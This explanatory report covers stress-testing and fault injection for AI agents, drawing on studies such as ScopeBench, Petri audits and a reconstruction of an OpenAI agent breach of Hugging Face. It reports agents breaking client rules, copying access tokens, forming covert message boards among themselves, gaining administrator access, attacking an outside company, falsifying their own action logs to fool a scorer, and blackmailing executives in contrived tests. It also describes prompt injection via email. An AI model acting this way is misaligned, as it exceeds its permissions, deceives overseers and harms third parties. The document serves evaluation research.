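A lock by itself is ambiguous, since a file may be read-only by accident and the user may be glad to have it unlocked. Lim and Neo therefore added an explicit ban to the project's instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then entirely stopped bypassing the lock, which suggests that they had misjudged what the user would allow. Kimi K3 kept bypassing it, which was clearly misconduct given the ban. Experimenters can use the same comparison, with and without a ban, to distinguish overreach from disobedience.

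*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 exercises in which an agent tests the security of a website and must recover a secret code. The agent is told the client's rules at the start, and it can reach the code only by breaking them. In one exercise, the agent may try to open a restricted helpdesk ticket but must not change who owns it, and the only way to read the ticket is to reassign it. An honest agent has to report that it couldn't get the code.

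Across eight models, agents broke the rules in 13% to 66% of runs. In 227 of the 1,440 runs they submitted the code, which proves they had broken the rules. A language-model judge found violations in another 331 runs, including attempts that failed. The judge was too strict, since an expert confirmed only 36 of 50 flagged runs in a blind check. Correcting for this lowers the range to about 4% to 62%. Caldwell and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for ordinary use, where an agent usually has a permitted way to finish the job.

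Models that completed more runs did not consistently break the rules less often. With no rules in force, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71%. With rules, Opus 4.8 broke them in 30% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 66%. Trinity Large Thinking broke the rules least often, but it completed only 12% of runs without them, so it may rarely have got far enough to take a forbidden route. A developer who tests an agent for misconduct should therefore check separately whether the agent is capable of it.

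In 46 runs, the agent obtained the code by breaking the rules but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognise that they had gone too far and then search for a permitted route until they ran out of turns. Scoring only the submitted result would have counted these runs as obedient.

A blocked action is not always misconduct. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that coding agents working under strict security settings hit at least one block in 675 of 2,051 trials. Trials with a network block averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for trials with a block on actions that needed extra privileges. An agent that retries a failed download ten times is persistent, but whether it is disobedient depends on what its instructions said about the network.

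OpenAI researchers have linked tool failures to misbehaviour outside purpose-built tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed coding sessions by OpenAI employees with simulated tools. They gave the simulator the original session partly so that it could reproduce outages, which they considered important because "unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment". They made this remark in passing and gave no rate, so it reports their experience, not a measurement. The remark fits a case Lim and Neo cite from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a user had asked the agent only to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the agent copied access tokens to another machine to restart it.

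### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, traces the first signs to May, when faults that nobody had planted made some training tasks impossible.

On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but its environment had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages to agents. It failed, but left a file on the service. On 12 May, another agent couldn't reach a data file it needed and left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. Agents were supposed to work separately, but others soon found such notes and began using the service to exchange messages.

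OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the breach:

- **Late May.** Agents used information from the message board to reach the internet. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation of hacking ability called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
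- **4–7 July.** The agents' activity overloaded the service and took it offline. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The next day, agents got past the new restrictions, set up another message board and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood in early July why the message board mattered.

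Impossible tasks also played a large part in July. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This association is very strong, but it does not isolate the effect of impossibility. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been merely very hard, and OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

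The breach was misconduct rather than a mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning from the July events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but went ahead because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat.

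Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found that about 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. The agents wanted to fool an automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions to the tasks.

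Natural faults may also have taught the model to behave this way. OpenAI found that during training, models increasingly looked for unauthorised ways around their environment, particularly when tools or internet access failed. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a specific time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Unnoticed faults in training can create habits that injected faults can later reveal in tests.

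The agents' instructions and harness mattered too. OpenAI had run the evaluation without the safeguards it gives customers, to measure the models' full hacking ability. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products.

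### Rebuilding the incident by hand

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, asked whether existing testing methods could have predicted the breach. They divided the incident into four steps and built a small sandbox for each, with a task the agent could not complete as intended. They ran each step 64 times and compared several models. They also tried to elicit the same behaviours with an automated search.

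| Step | What the agent faced | Behaviour of interest | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spreadsheet data stored online, with no internet access | Writing files to a shared service while looking for a way around the block | Common |
| 2 | A missing data file, with signs that other agents had similar ones | Asking other agents for help | Rare |
| 3 | An impossible hacking exercise and requests for help from other agents | Telling other agents how to get around restrictions | Varied greatly by model |
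| 4 | An exercise with a missing file and notes describing a way online | Using the notes to break into outside systems | Very common |

In the first step, GLM 5.2, an open model from China, tried an unauthorised route to the internet in all 64 runs and left test files on the shared service in 7. It expressed reservations about hacking in only two runs and went ahead in both. In 47 runs, however, it expressed concern that making up the missing data would be deceptive. A test that checked only for invented data could have given this agent a good score despite its attempts to break out of its sandbox.

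The second step, asking for help, was hard to reproduce with any model. Agents asked much more often when Slocum and colleagues added a sentence telling them that they had been trained to collaborate. OpenAI does train its models to work together, so the real agents may have been more likely to ask for help. The third step depended on whether agents paid attention to each other. GLM 5.2 mentioned other agents in its reasoning in 2% of runs, while its successor, GLM 5.3, did so in 92% and often shared what it had found.

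Several differences limit the comparison with the real incident. The sandboxes were much simpler, which may have pushed agents toward the few forbidden routes available. Programs replaced the other agents, and Slocum and colleagues had to guess what notes the real agents had seen before asking for help. Safety restrictions prevented them from testing some recent models on the hacking exercises, and they did not have the internal OpenAI model that was responsible for most of the attack. Agents also often suspected they were being tested.

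The experiment also tested the steps of the incident separately rather than as a chain. Each sandbox contained whatever the earlier steps would have left behind, so the results are failure rates for each step, assuming the earlier ones had already happened. The fourth step, for instance, measures what an agent does with notes about a way to get online, but not how likely such notes are to appear.

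An action that is rare for one agent can become almost inevitable when many agents run. Suppose an agent that lacks a file asks other agents for help once in 1,000 runs. An experimenter who ran the test 64 times would have a 94% chance of seeing no requests, but if 5,000 agents faced the same problem, there would be a more than 99% chance of at least one. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, though not all had impossible tasks. A single note can then change the behaviour of every agent that reads it. Testing agents one at a time misses that effect, even if the estimate for each agent is accurate.

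### Would fault injection have foreseen the breach?

The triggers were ordinary, which supports the case for fault injection. An unreachable website and a missing file are among the easiest faults to inject, and researchers had published tests with impossible tasks and missing files in 2025. Guo and colleagues noted that OpenAI itself had used similar scenarios, such as sabotaged tools, to test GPT-5 for deception. If an experimenter had cut off a capable agent's internet access and watched what it did to nearby services, they would probably have seen it try to get around the block. If the real model resembled GLM 5.2 in this respect, a handful of runs would have been enough to see this.

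But the experimenter would have needed to watch those services. Zhong and colleagues looked for cheating on tests, and Guo and colleagues looked for concealed failures and made-up files. Neither group would have recorded a note left for another agent. Guo and colleagues also blocked their agents from writing their own code to read files, which kept the experiment simple but removed one possible workaround. To observe the message board forming, an experimenter would have had to give many agents a shared service and enough freedom to misuse it.

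Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that few people would have thought to do this. Standard tests did not measure most of the behaviours behind the breach, and AI safety researchers had not marked them as especially worrying. They write that their reconstruction succeeded only because they knew what to look for, and even then took a lot of work. The reconstruction is good evidence that blocked resources can elicit these behaviours, but only weakly supports the claim that anyone would have found them in advance.

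Fault injection could therefore have shown that the model was willing to break out of its environment when a task became impossible. The developer would have been much less likely to predict from such tests that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company. The first finding might still have justified tighter containment, because an agent that attacks the systems around it is dangerous even if the developer can't foresee its target.

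But OpenAI already had evidence of that danger. By 5 July its own agents had reached the internet without permission, gained administrator access to an internal service and taken it offline. These natural failures were more convincing than any injected fault because nobody had contrived them, yet the evaluations resumed two days later. An earlier experiment might have helped staff recognise the message board as a warning, but a report of misbehaviour in a sandbox could just as easily have met the same response as the June alert.

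In a chaos experiment like those Netflix runs, the team would have decided in advance when to stop. OpenAI's on-call staff instead had to judge an unfamiliar situation as it developed. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for the most severe alerts from a new system that monitors agents' reasoning and actions. Its teams are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders in June had confirmed the activity was real, so under that rule they would have been expected to stop the evaluation two weeks before the breach.

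## What does an adversarial search for failures add, and what does it give up?

Slocum and colleagues knew which behaviours to look for, but a developer testing a new agent usually doesn't, and has time to inject only a small fraction of the possible faults. The developer can choose faults at random, choose them in proportion to how often they occur in practice, or search for faults that make the agent fail.

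Choosing faults at random is simple and works on any system. But according to *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016), it rarely finds failures that require several particular faults at once, and it wastes runs on faults that could never affect a user.

Choosing faults in proportion to observed incidents makes the experiment resemble ordinary use. If timeouts made up 60% of the booking tool's recorded faults and false success messages 1%, the airline would inject them in those shares. The agent's average failure rate in the experiment would then approximate its failure rate per fault in service. But a rare fault would get few runs, however much damage it could do, and a fault missing from the incident records would get none.

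An adversarial search does most of its runs where the agent looks weakest, so it usually finds more failures for the same effort. But the share of runs that fail then depends partly on how good the search is.

### Searching for a likely accident

Adaptive stress testing is a search method that engineers developed for aviation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They were looking for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search works like this:

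1. A simulator places two aircraft on courses that could bring them together, drawn from a statistical model of real air traffic.
2. At each moment, a search program chooses how the pilots fly when ACAS X has given them no instruction.
3. The program scores each choice by the logarithm of its probability under the traffic model, so unlikely manoeuvres cost more.
4. If the aircraft nearly collide, the program earns a fixed reward. Otherwise it loses points according to how far apart they stayed.
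5. The program replays the encounter, 2,000 times in this experiment, and concentrates on choices that have scored well.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near collision. Without the third step, it might return accidents from which engineers would learn very little. For example, a driver can almost always cause a crash by swerving into oncoming traffic at the last moment, and no design of the other car would prevent it.

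The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters, while random sampling with the same computing time found none. In some cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction, so a pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. In some encounters with three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages and none got out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

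The 18% can't be used as an accident rate, because the search was trying to cause collisions. When other engineers sampled nearly six million encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 1.7 per 10,000. The search's figure is roughly a thousand times higher, mainly for that reason. The 82 encounters in which the search found no near collision are also hard to interpret, since one may have been impossible or the program may have missed it.

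Lee and colleagues also used the method to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They ran both systems side by side through 2,700 encounters and searched for cases where only one failed. They found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Because the search effort was the same in both directions, the comparison is more informative than either count alone. A developer could compare two versions of an agent in the same way.

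*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars. The method is harder to apply to AI agents because the search needs a probability for every disturbance and works much faster with a measure of how close each run came to failure. For aircraft, that measure can be the distance between them, but there may be no equivalent number for how close an agent came to deleting a database.

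### Working backwards from a success

Netflix's engineers had a different problem: there were too many possible combinations of faults to test. Opening the Netflix app involves dozens of services with hundreds of points where something could go wrong, and Alvaro and colleagues estimated that testing every combination would take about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. They used lineage-driven fault injection, which involves taking a request that succeeded and working out what made it succeed.

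Alvaro and Tymon argue in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that expert chaos engineers already work out everything that supports a good outcome, then look for a set of faults that would remove all of that support. The automated version records which services contributed to a success, calculates a set of faults that would block every known route to it, and injects them. If the user sees an error, the engineers have found a bug. If the request still succeeds, the system must have had another route, which the program adds to its map before choosing the next set of faults.

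In one experiment, the program disabled a stored copy of the list of films, and other services rebuilt the list. After that, the program disabled the stored copy only together with part of the replacement route. It covered all the fault combinations it had identified as relevant in just under 200 experiments and found 11 critical failures, several of which required more than one fault.

For the booking agent, the method would start from the outcome in which the customer has the right date. Either a true success message or a lookup that exposes a false one can produce that outcome. The method would therefore test a false message together with a failed lookup, without first testing thousands of other pairs of faults.

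But an agent may look up the booking in one run and skip it in the next, so surviving a fault once is weak evidence that the agent will survive it again. Netflix also recorded a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed, which would miss an agent that gives the wrong date 2% of the time. An airline using this method would have to repeat each experiment many times before ruling out a fault as a cause of failure.

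### Auditors that invent scenarios

Adaptive stress testing and lineage-driven fault injection both choose from predefined disturbances. An auditing agent is a language model that also invents the scenario. Anthropic released Petri, a widely used framework for this, in October 2025 and has since used it to assess every new Claude model, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs and AISI now develop it together, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 ready-made scenarios.

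A researcher gives Petri a *seed*, a short instruction such as "test whether the agent hides a failed booking". The auditor plans a scenario, writes the target model's instructions and invents tools for it. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the reply, so it can inject a false success message. It also plays the user. If an approach isn't working, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

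Rolling back a conversation helps the auditor find failures but distorts the measured failure rate. If an auditor tries five versions of a conversation and the target lies in one, the audit has found a lie even though the target lied in only a fifth of the attempts. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes experiments with rollbacks turned off to make the results easier to measure.

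The score also depends on the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri with a system whose specially trained auditor tests real coding agents in a live environment. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target, Petri produced a harm and risk score of 13.0 and the other system produced 82.1. A low score may therefore mean that the target is safe or the auditor is weak.

Slocum and colleagues built on Petri to see whether an auditor could reproduce the behaviours behind the Hugging Face breach. They gave the auditor a general description of each behaviour and little or no information about the original environment. GLM 5.2 was both auditor and target, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. The auditor eventually elicited all four behaviours. Asking other agents for help was by far the rarest, as it had been in the manual experiments, and eliciting it took most of the compute.

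At first, every audit started from scratch. If one audit in 100 succeeds, it takes about 160 audits to have an 80% chance of at least one success. Slocum and colleagues then ran the audits in waves. Before each wave, another copy of GLM 5.2 reviewed the previous audits and suggested new ideas. This cut the compute needed for an 80% chance of eliciting the rarest behaviour by a factor of 2.2. In the example above, that would be like running 73 audits instead of 160.

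That is a useful saving, but the researchers still told the auditor which behaviour to look for.

### Environments with hostile content

Some faults come from attackers, who are themselves searching for failures. An agent reads web pages, emails and documents that strangers may have written, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

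Testers can plant harmless versions of such content in a sandbox. The airline might hide, in a customer's attachment, an instruction to send a refund to a different account, then check whether the agent obeys.

The past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to their future frequency. A database bug doesn't become more common after it first causes a failure, but an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to every airline using the same agent. Finding one such message in testing may be reason enough to fix the agent, even if no attacker has used it yet.

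### From a found failure to a rate

For accidental faults, the developer usually wants to know how often the failure would occur. *Importance sampling* can recover that rate from an experiment that makes rare circumstances common. It counts each failure at a reduced weight, according to how much more often the experiment produced its circumstances than ordinary use would. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in terms of test runs is:

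**estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum, over all failed runs, of p/q**

Here N is the total number of runs, *p* is the probability of a run's circumstances in ordinary use, and *q* is their probability in the experiment. The agent is the same in both, so only the circumstances affect the weight.

Suppose the booking tool falsely reports success in 1 task in 10,000. The airline injects that fault in half of 1,000 runs, and the agent gives the wrong date in 10 of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.000002, or two per million tasks. Multiplying the agent's 2% failure rate when the fault occurs by the fault's natural rate gives the same answer. With only 10 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one to 3.7 per million, but 1,000 ordinary tasks would have had only a 0.2% chance of containing even one such failure.

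The weights matter most when failures have different causes. Suppose the agent also gave the wrong date in one of the 500 runs without the fault. Fault-free tasks make up 99.99% of ordinary use but only half of the experiment, so this failure has a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate from two per million to about 2,000 per million. A simple count of 11 failures in 1,000 runs would give it no more weight than any of the other ten.

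The method also goes wrong if the experiment rarely or never includes a circumstance that matters. If a fault occurs in 1 ordinary task in 1,000 but in only 1 test run in 100,000, each resulting failure has a weight of 100. Most experiments would never include the fault and would give too low an estimate, while an occasional one would include it and give an estimate that is far too high. If the experiment can't produce the fault, the estimate leaves it out.

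The problem is more basic for scenarios that an auditor invents, because nobody knows *p*. Lee and colleagues could take the probability of a manoeuvre from a traffic model based on radar records of the whole national airspace. There are no comparable records of how often an airline's agent faces a failed booking, an impatient supervisor and a threat of replacement in the same task. Without *p*, the airline can't calculate the weights, and more test runs would not supply it.

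Averaging over many invented scenarios doesn't solve the problem either, because the average would depend mostly on which scenarios the researchers had chosen. In the coding audits by Lim and Neo, the share of sessions with the unwanted behaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, depending largely on the scenario.

The calculation is possible when the model is the only source of chance. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it might write next, so someone with access to the model can calculate the probability of a whole answer. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights to make a chosen event more common, then corrected for the change by importance sampling. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary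 sampling. However, its estimates for the rarest events on the smaller model could still be off by a factor of about 16.

Those experiments used small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and simple events such as the appearance of a particular word. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports gains on more realistic behaviour, namely how often two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters flattered users or made things up. Both sets of experiments fixed the input, so the results give the chance of a bad answer to a particular request, but not the chance that anyone will make that request.

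Estimating the probability of a failure is harder when there are many possible inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling then requires the exact probability of each input. For the rarest events, the search often finds no input that causes the failure, so the estimate is zero. A developer could mistake this for evidence that the failure is impossible.

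### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A developer who can draw test cases from ordinary use can also extrapolate from them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) noted that a test case is informative even if the model handles it correctly, because asking the same question many times may show that the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. They call this rate the question's *elicitation probability*, and they found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of questions grows predictably as the set gets larger.

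Suppose the agent fails 0.1% of the time in the most dangerous of 100 booking scenarios and 1% of the time in the most dangerous of 1,000. The forecast uses the negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, which falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Under the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, it should fall by about another third with each tenfold increase in scenarios, to 3.1 for 10,000 and 2.0 for 100,000. These values correspond to failure rates of about 5% and 13%. The airline could thus predict that a deployment with 100,000 scenarios would include one in which the agent fails about one time in eight, without having seen such a scenario. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities instead of relying on two points.

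Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

They also forecast harm spread thinly over many requests, where at least one harmful answer can be likely although no single request looks dangerous.

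The forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the ones in the sample. They would fail if the airline connected its agent to a new payment system or if attackers changed their methods. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, using models from 2024 that answered questions rather than carrying out long tasks. Their tests of power-seeking used multiple-choice questions, and they caution that a model might act differently in a more open setting. The method also doesn't work on scenarios from an auditor that is trying to cause failures, because those are not a sample of ordinary use.

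### The dispute over contrived scenarios

The best-known contrived scenarios are Anthropic's blackmail tests of 2025. A model handled email at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair.

Critics object that such tests provide little evidence about deployment, because real agents seldom find a threat and a means of blackmail together in their email. Jones and colleagues similarly argue that searches in general can find behaviours too rare to matter in practice. A model may also be responding to the scenario as a story. When Anthropic used Petri to place models in fictional organisations that were doing something wrong, some models tried to report it to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.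 Anthropic suggested that the models were following narrative patterns more than trying to prevent harm.

Defenders of these tests reply that the tests show what a model can do. Even in an artificial setting, a single case of blackmail disproves the claim that a model would never resort to it. Anthropic argues that individual cases of worrying behaviour are informative whatever the average scores, and deserve further investigation. Such cases can also justify precautions. A company that knows its agent is capable of blackmail has a reason to limit what the agent can read and whom it can contact, even before anyone has estimated the risk.

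Both sides can be right, since one is talking about how often failures happen and the other about whether they can happen. They disagree more directly about whether the artificial setting causes the behaviour, which experiments can test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave Petri's auditor real system instructions, tool descriptions and code. A judge comparing audits with real sessions then mistook the audit for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This is evidence against the view that models cheat only because the setting looks fake, although the judge could still usually tell the difference and the study covered only one kind of misconduct.

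Anthropic's own follow-up to the reporting tests supports the critics more. Researchers removed features of the scenario one at a time. Models were much less likely to report wrongdoing when their instructions no longer encouraged them to act independently, and somewhat less likely when the organisation's leaders were not involved.

A developer can do the same with any failure a search finds. Suppose the booking agent lies to a customer after a failed change, an impatient message from a supervisor and a threat of replacement. The developer can remove the threat, then the supervisor's message, and rerun the task many times at each stage. If the agent still lies when only the failed change is left, that change is enough to trigger the lie, and the airline can count failed changes in its own records.

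## How closely do injected faults resemble real ones?

If the booking agent lies to a customer after a failure that an experimenter planted, the airline needs to know whether it would also lie after a natural one. That depends on the *representativeness* of the planted fault, which has three parts:

- **Kind.** The fault is of a type that occurs in use.
- **Frequency.** The mix of faults in the experiment matches the mix in use, or the developer knows both well enough to correct for the difference.
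- **Effect.** The fault leads to the same behaviour as its natural counterpart.

A planted fault can be the same type as a real one but occur in a different context. The airline's false success message is the right type of fault, because the booking tool really does drop changes. But the real message appears when the database is busy, so it may follow several slow replies, which may make an agent more inclined to check. De Rosa and colleagues write that representativeness depends partly on a fault's location, its context and the conditions that activate it.

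### Counting natural faults with planted ones

Programmers were already relying on the resemblance between planted and natural faults in the 1970s, when they used *fault seeding* to estimate how many bugs a program still contained. Someone plants known bugs in the program, and testers who don't know where they are search for bugs as usual. If the testers find 80% of the planted bugs, they have presumably found about 80% of the natural ones too. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an exercise of this type, which comes down to one formula:

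**estimated natural bugs = natural bugs found × (bugs planted / planted bugs found)**

Suppose engineers plant 50 bugs in the booking tool, and testers find 40 of them along with 20 natural bugs. If the testers found the same 80% of the natural bugs, there are 20/0.8 = 25 natural bugs, and five remain. But if natural bugs are only half as easy to find as planted ones, the testers found 40% of them, so there are 50 and 30 remain. The engineers couldn't tell from their counts which estimate was right.

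*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises a test of the assumptions behind error seeding. The experimenters took 17 Pascal programs, written by different programmers to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran before it failed. Both planted and natural errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, which supported the assumption that the two groups were roughly comparable. But errors of the same type differed in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

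Andrews (2005) found that bugs generated by a program were similar to real ones, while bugs that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Using hand-planted bugs would therefore make the estimate of remaining bugs too high. Similarly, a fault that an engineer designs to fool an agent could make the agent look worse than it is.

### Artificial bugs and real ones

Programmers call the generated bugs *mutants*. A tool makes them by applying small changes throughout a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a statement. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) compared about 230,000 mutants with 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs, to see whether tests that catch the mutants also catch the real bugs.

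Mutants, which are small faults deliberately added to code, had counterparts in 73% of the real bugs. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger rules for making mutants, and 17% had no counterpart at all. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, and this correlation was stronger than the one between real bugs caught and the share of code the tests ran. Mutants are therefore useful stand-ins for most of these bugs.

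Even that sample of real bugs was selective. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 code changes that looked like bug fixes, and discarded any that they could not compile, reproduce or separate from unrelated changes. This process is likely to exclude bugs that appear only occasionally. *PyResBugs* (2025) contains 5,007 bugs from Python projects, all of which escaped testing and reached use. It leaves out the bugs that tests reveal because developers usually fix those, which makes them a poor guide to the bugs that escape.

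A mutant can also be useful for checking tests without showing how a system behaves when something breaks. De Rosa and colleagues compared ProFIPy, which plants bugs by fixed rules, with two language models they had trained on the PyResBugs collection. All three altered the same 37 functions in OpenStack and caused visible failures in similar numbers of runs, with 19 for ProFIPy and 18 and 22 for the language models.

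The types of failure differed between ProFIPy and the language models. In the 20 functions from OpenStack's computing service, ProFIPy's bugs crashed the service once, while those from the two language models crashed it six and five times. ProFIPy's bugs caused seven silent failures, in which OpenStack reported success but left something unusable, compared with two and four for the language models. These counts are small, but they suggest that engineers could measure the same overall failure rate with either source of bugs and still reach different conclusions about how severe or visible the failures would be. The experiment included no natural OpenStack failures, so it doesn't show which source produced more realistic ones.

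### When a simple fault is enough

Crude faults can still find serious problems. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), the source of the 92% figure that Netflix's engineers cited, examined 198 severe user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software correctly detected and signalled a minor error, but the code meant to handle it did the wrong thing. In one case, a programmer had written a log message and the note "TODO" instead of code to handle the error, and the resulting failure took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

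The original causes were often hard to recreate. One cluster failed after a rare sequence of events produced a rare error that nobody had tested. A tester could have exposed the bug every time by passing that error directly to the code, without recreating the sequence. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of error handling could have caught the underlying fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. For such tests, an injected error has to resemble a natural one only at the point where the code receives it.

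*A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to three large Java applications. The tool raised errors at 339 places where the code was meant to handle them. At 18 of them, the application behaved as if nothing had gone wrong. Another 34 were so weak that developers might struggle to trace a failure back to them.

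Yuan and colleagues suggested starting from each piece of error-handling code and working backwards to a test that reaches it, rather than injecting errors at random. The systems they studied had already been through random error-injection tests. Of the 198 failures, 77% needed more than one event, such as starting a service and then losing a connection, and the order of events usually mattered. Their method is hard to apply to an agent, which has no list of error handlers to work through and may respond differently to the same error on another run.

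Only 25% of the 150 less severe failures in the study involved mishandled errors. Natella, Winter and colleagues planted more than 10,000 bugs in ten C and C++ programs to see what the faulty component would pass to the rest of the program (*Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*). In 55.6% of the runs where the planted bug executed, it corrupted the data being passed, often without any error signal. Most corrupted values were only slightly wrong. They concluded that testers who inject only error codes and crashes miss much of what real bugs do.

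If agents' tools fail in the same way, a change fee of €59 instead of €60 may be a more realistic fault than a reply full of random characters. But the bugs in this experiment were artificial, and a tool that returns text may fail differently from a C program that returns a number.

### A fault profile from public bug reports

MCP-Injector's *fault profile*, the mix of fault types and durations it injects, comes from public records of real problems. *IBIR* (2020) had already used bug reports to choose which bugs to plant in ordinary software. For agents, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* collected up to 200 recent discussions of bugs and code changes from each of 1,774 public projects that provide tools through MCP. Filtering left 57,240 discussion threads, which OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted by what had gone wrong and how long the problem lasted.

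Most of the threads (42,411) didn't describe a failure, and another 1,005 were too unclear to use. The injector chooses each fault in proportion to how often it appears in the remaining 13,824. For example, 9,075 of them described an explicit error that recurred until somebody fixed it, so the injector chooses that fault about 66% of the time.

To check the sorting, two researchers labelled 117 threads independently. Their agreement was 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for its duration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the profile contains kinds of fault that occur in practice. The researchers chose other details by hand, including the length of delays and how much of a reply to corrupt, so the threads do not show that the injected faults are as severe as real ones.

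The frequencies are less reliable because, as the researchers acknowledge, public bug reports over-represent lasting, reproducible failures. Developers probably don't bother to report a tool that fails once and then works. Permanent faults made up 91.3% of the profile and transient ones 0.75%, yet Iannillo, who led the work, had earlier written that most production incidents are transient.

Underreporting of transient faults could substantially distort estimates of an agent's failure rate. Suppose developers are 100 times less likely to report a transient fault than a longer-lasting one. Correcting for this would raise the share of transient faults from 0.75% of reported faults to about 43% of faults in use. If an agent fails in 10% of tasks with a transient fault and 60% of tasks with any other fault, its average failure rate would be about 60% under the published profile and 39% under the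 corrected one. The factor of 100 is invented, and the real one can't be calculated from the threads.

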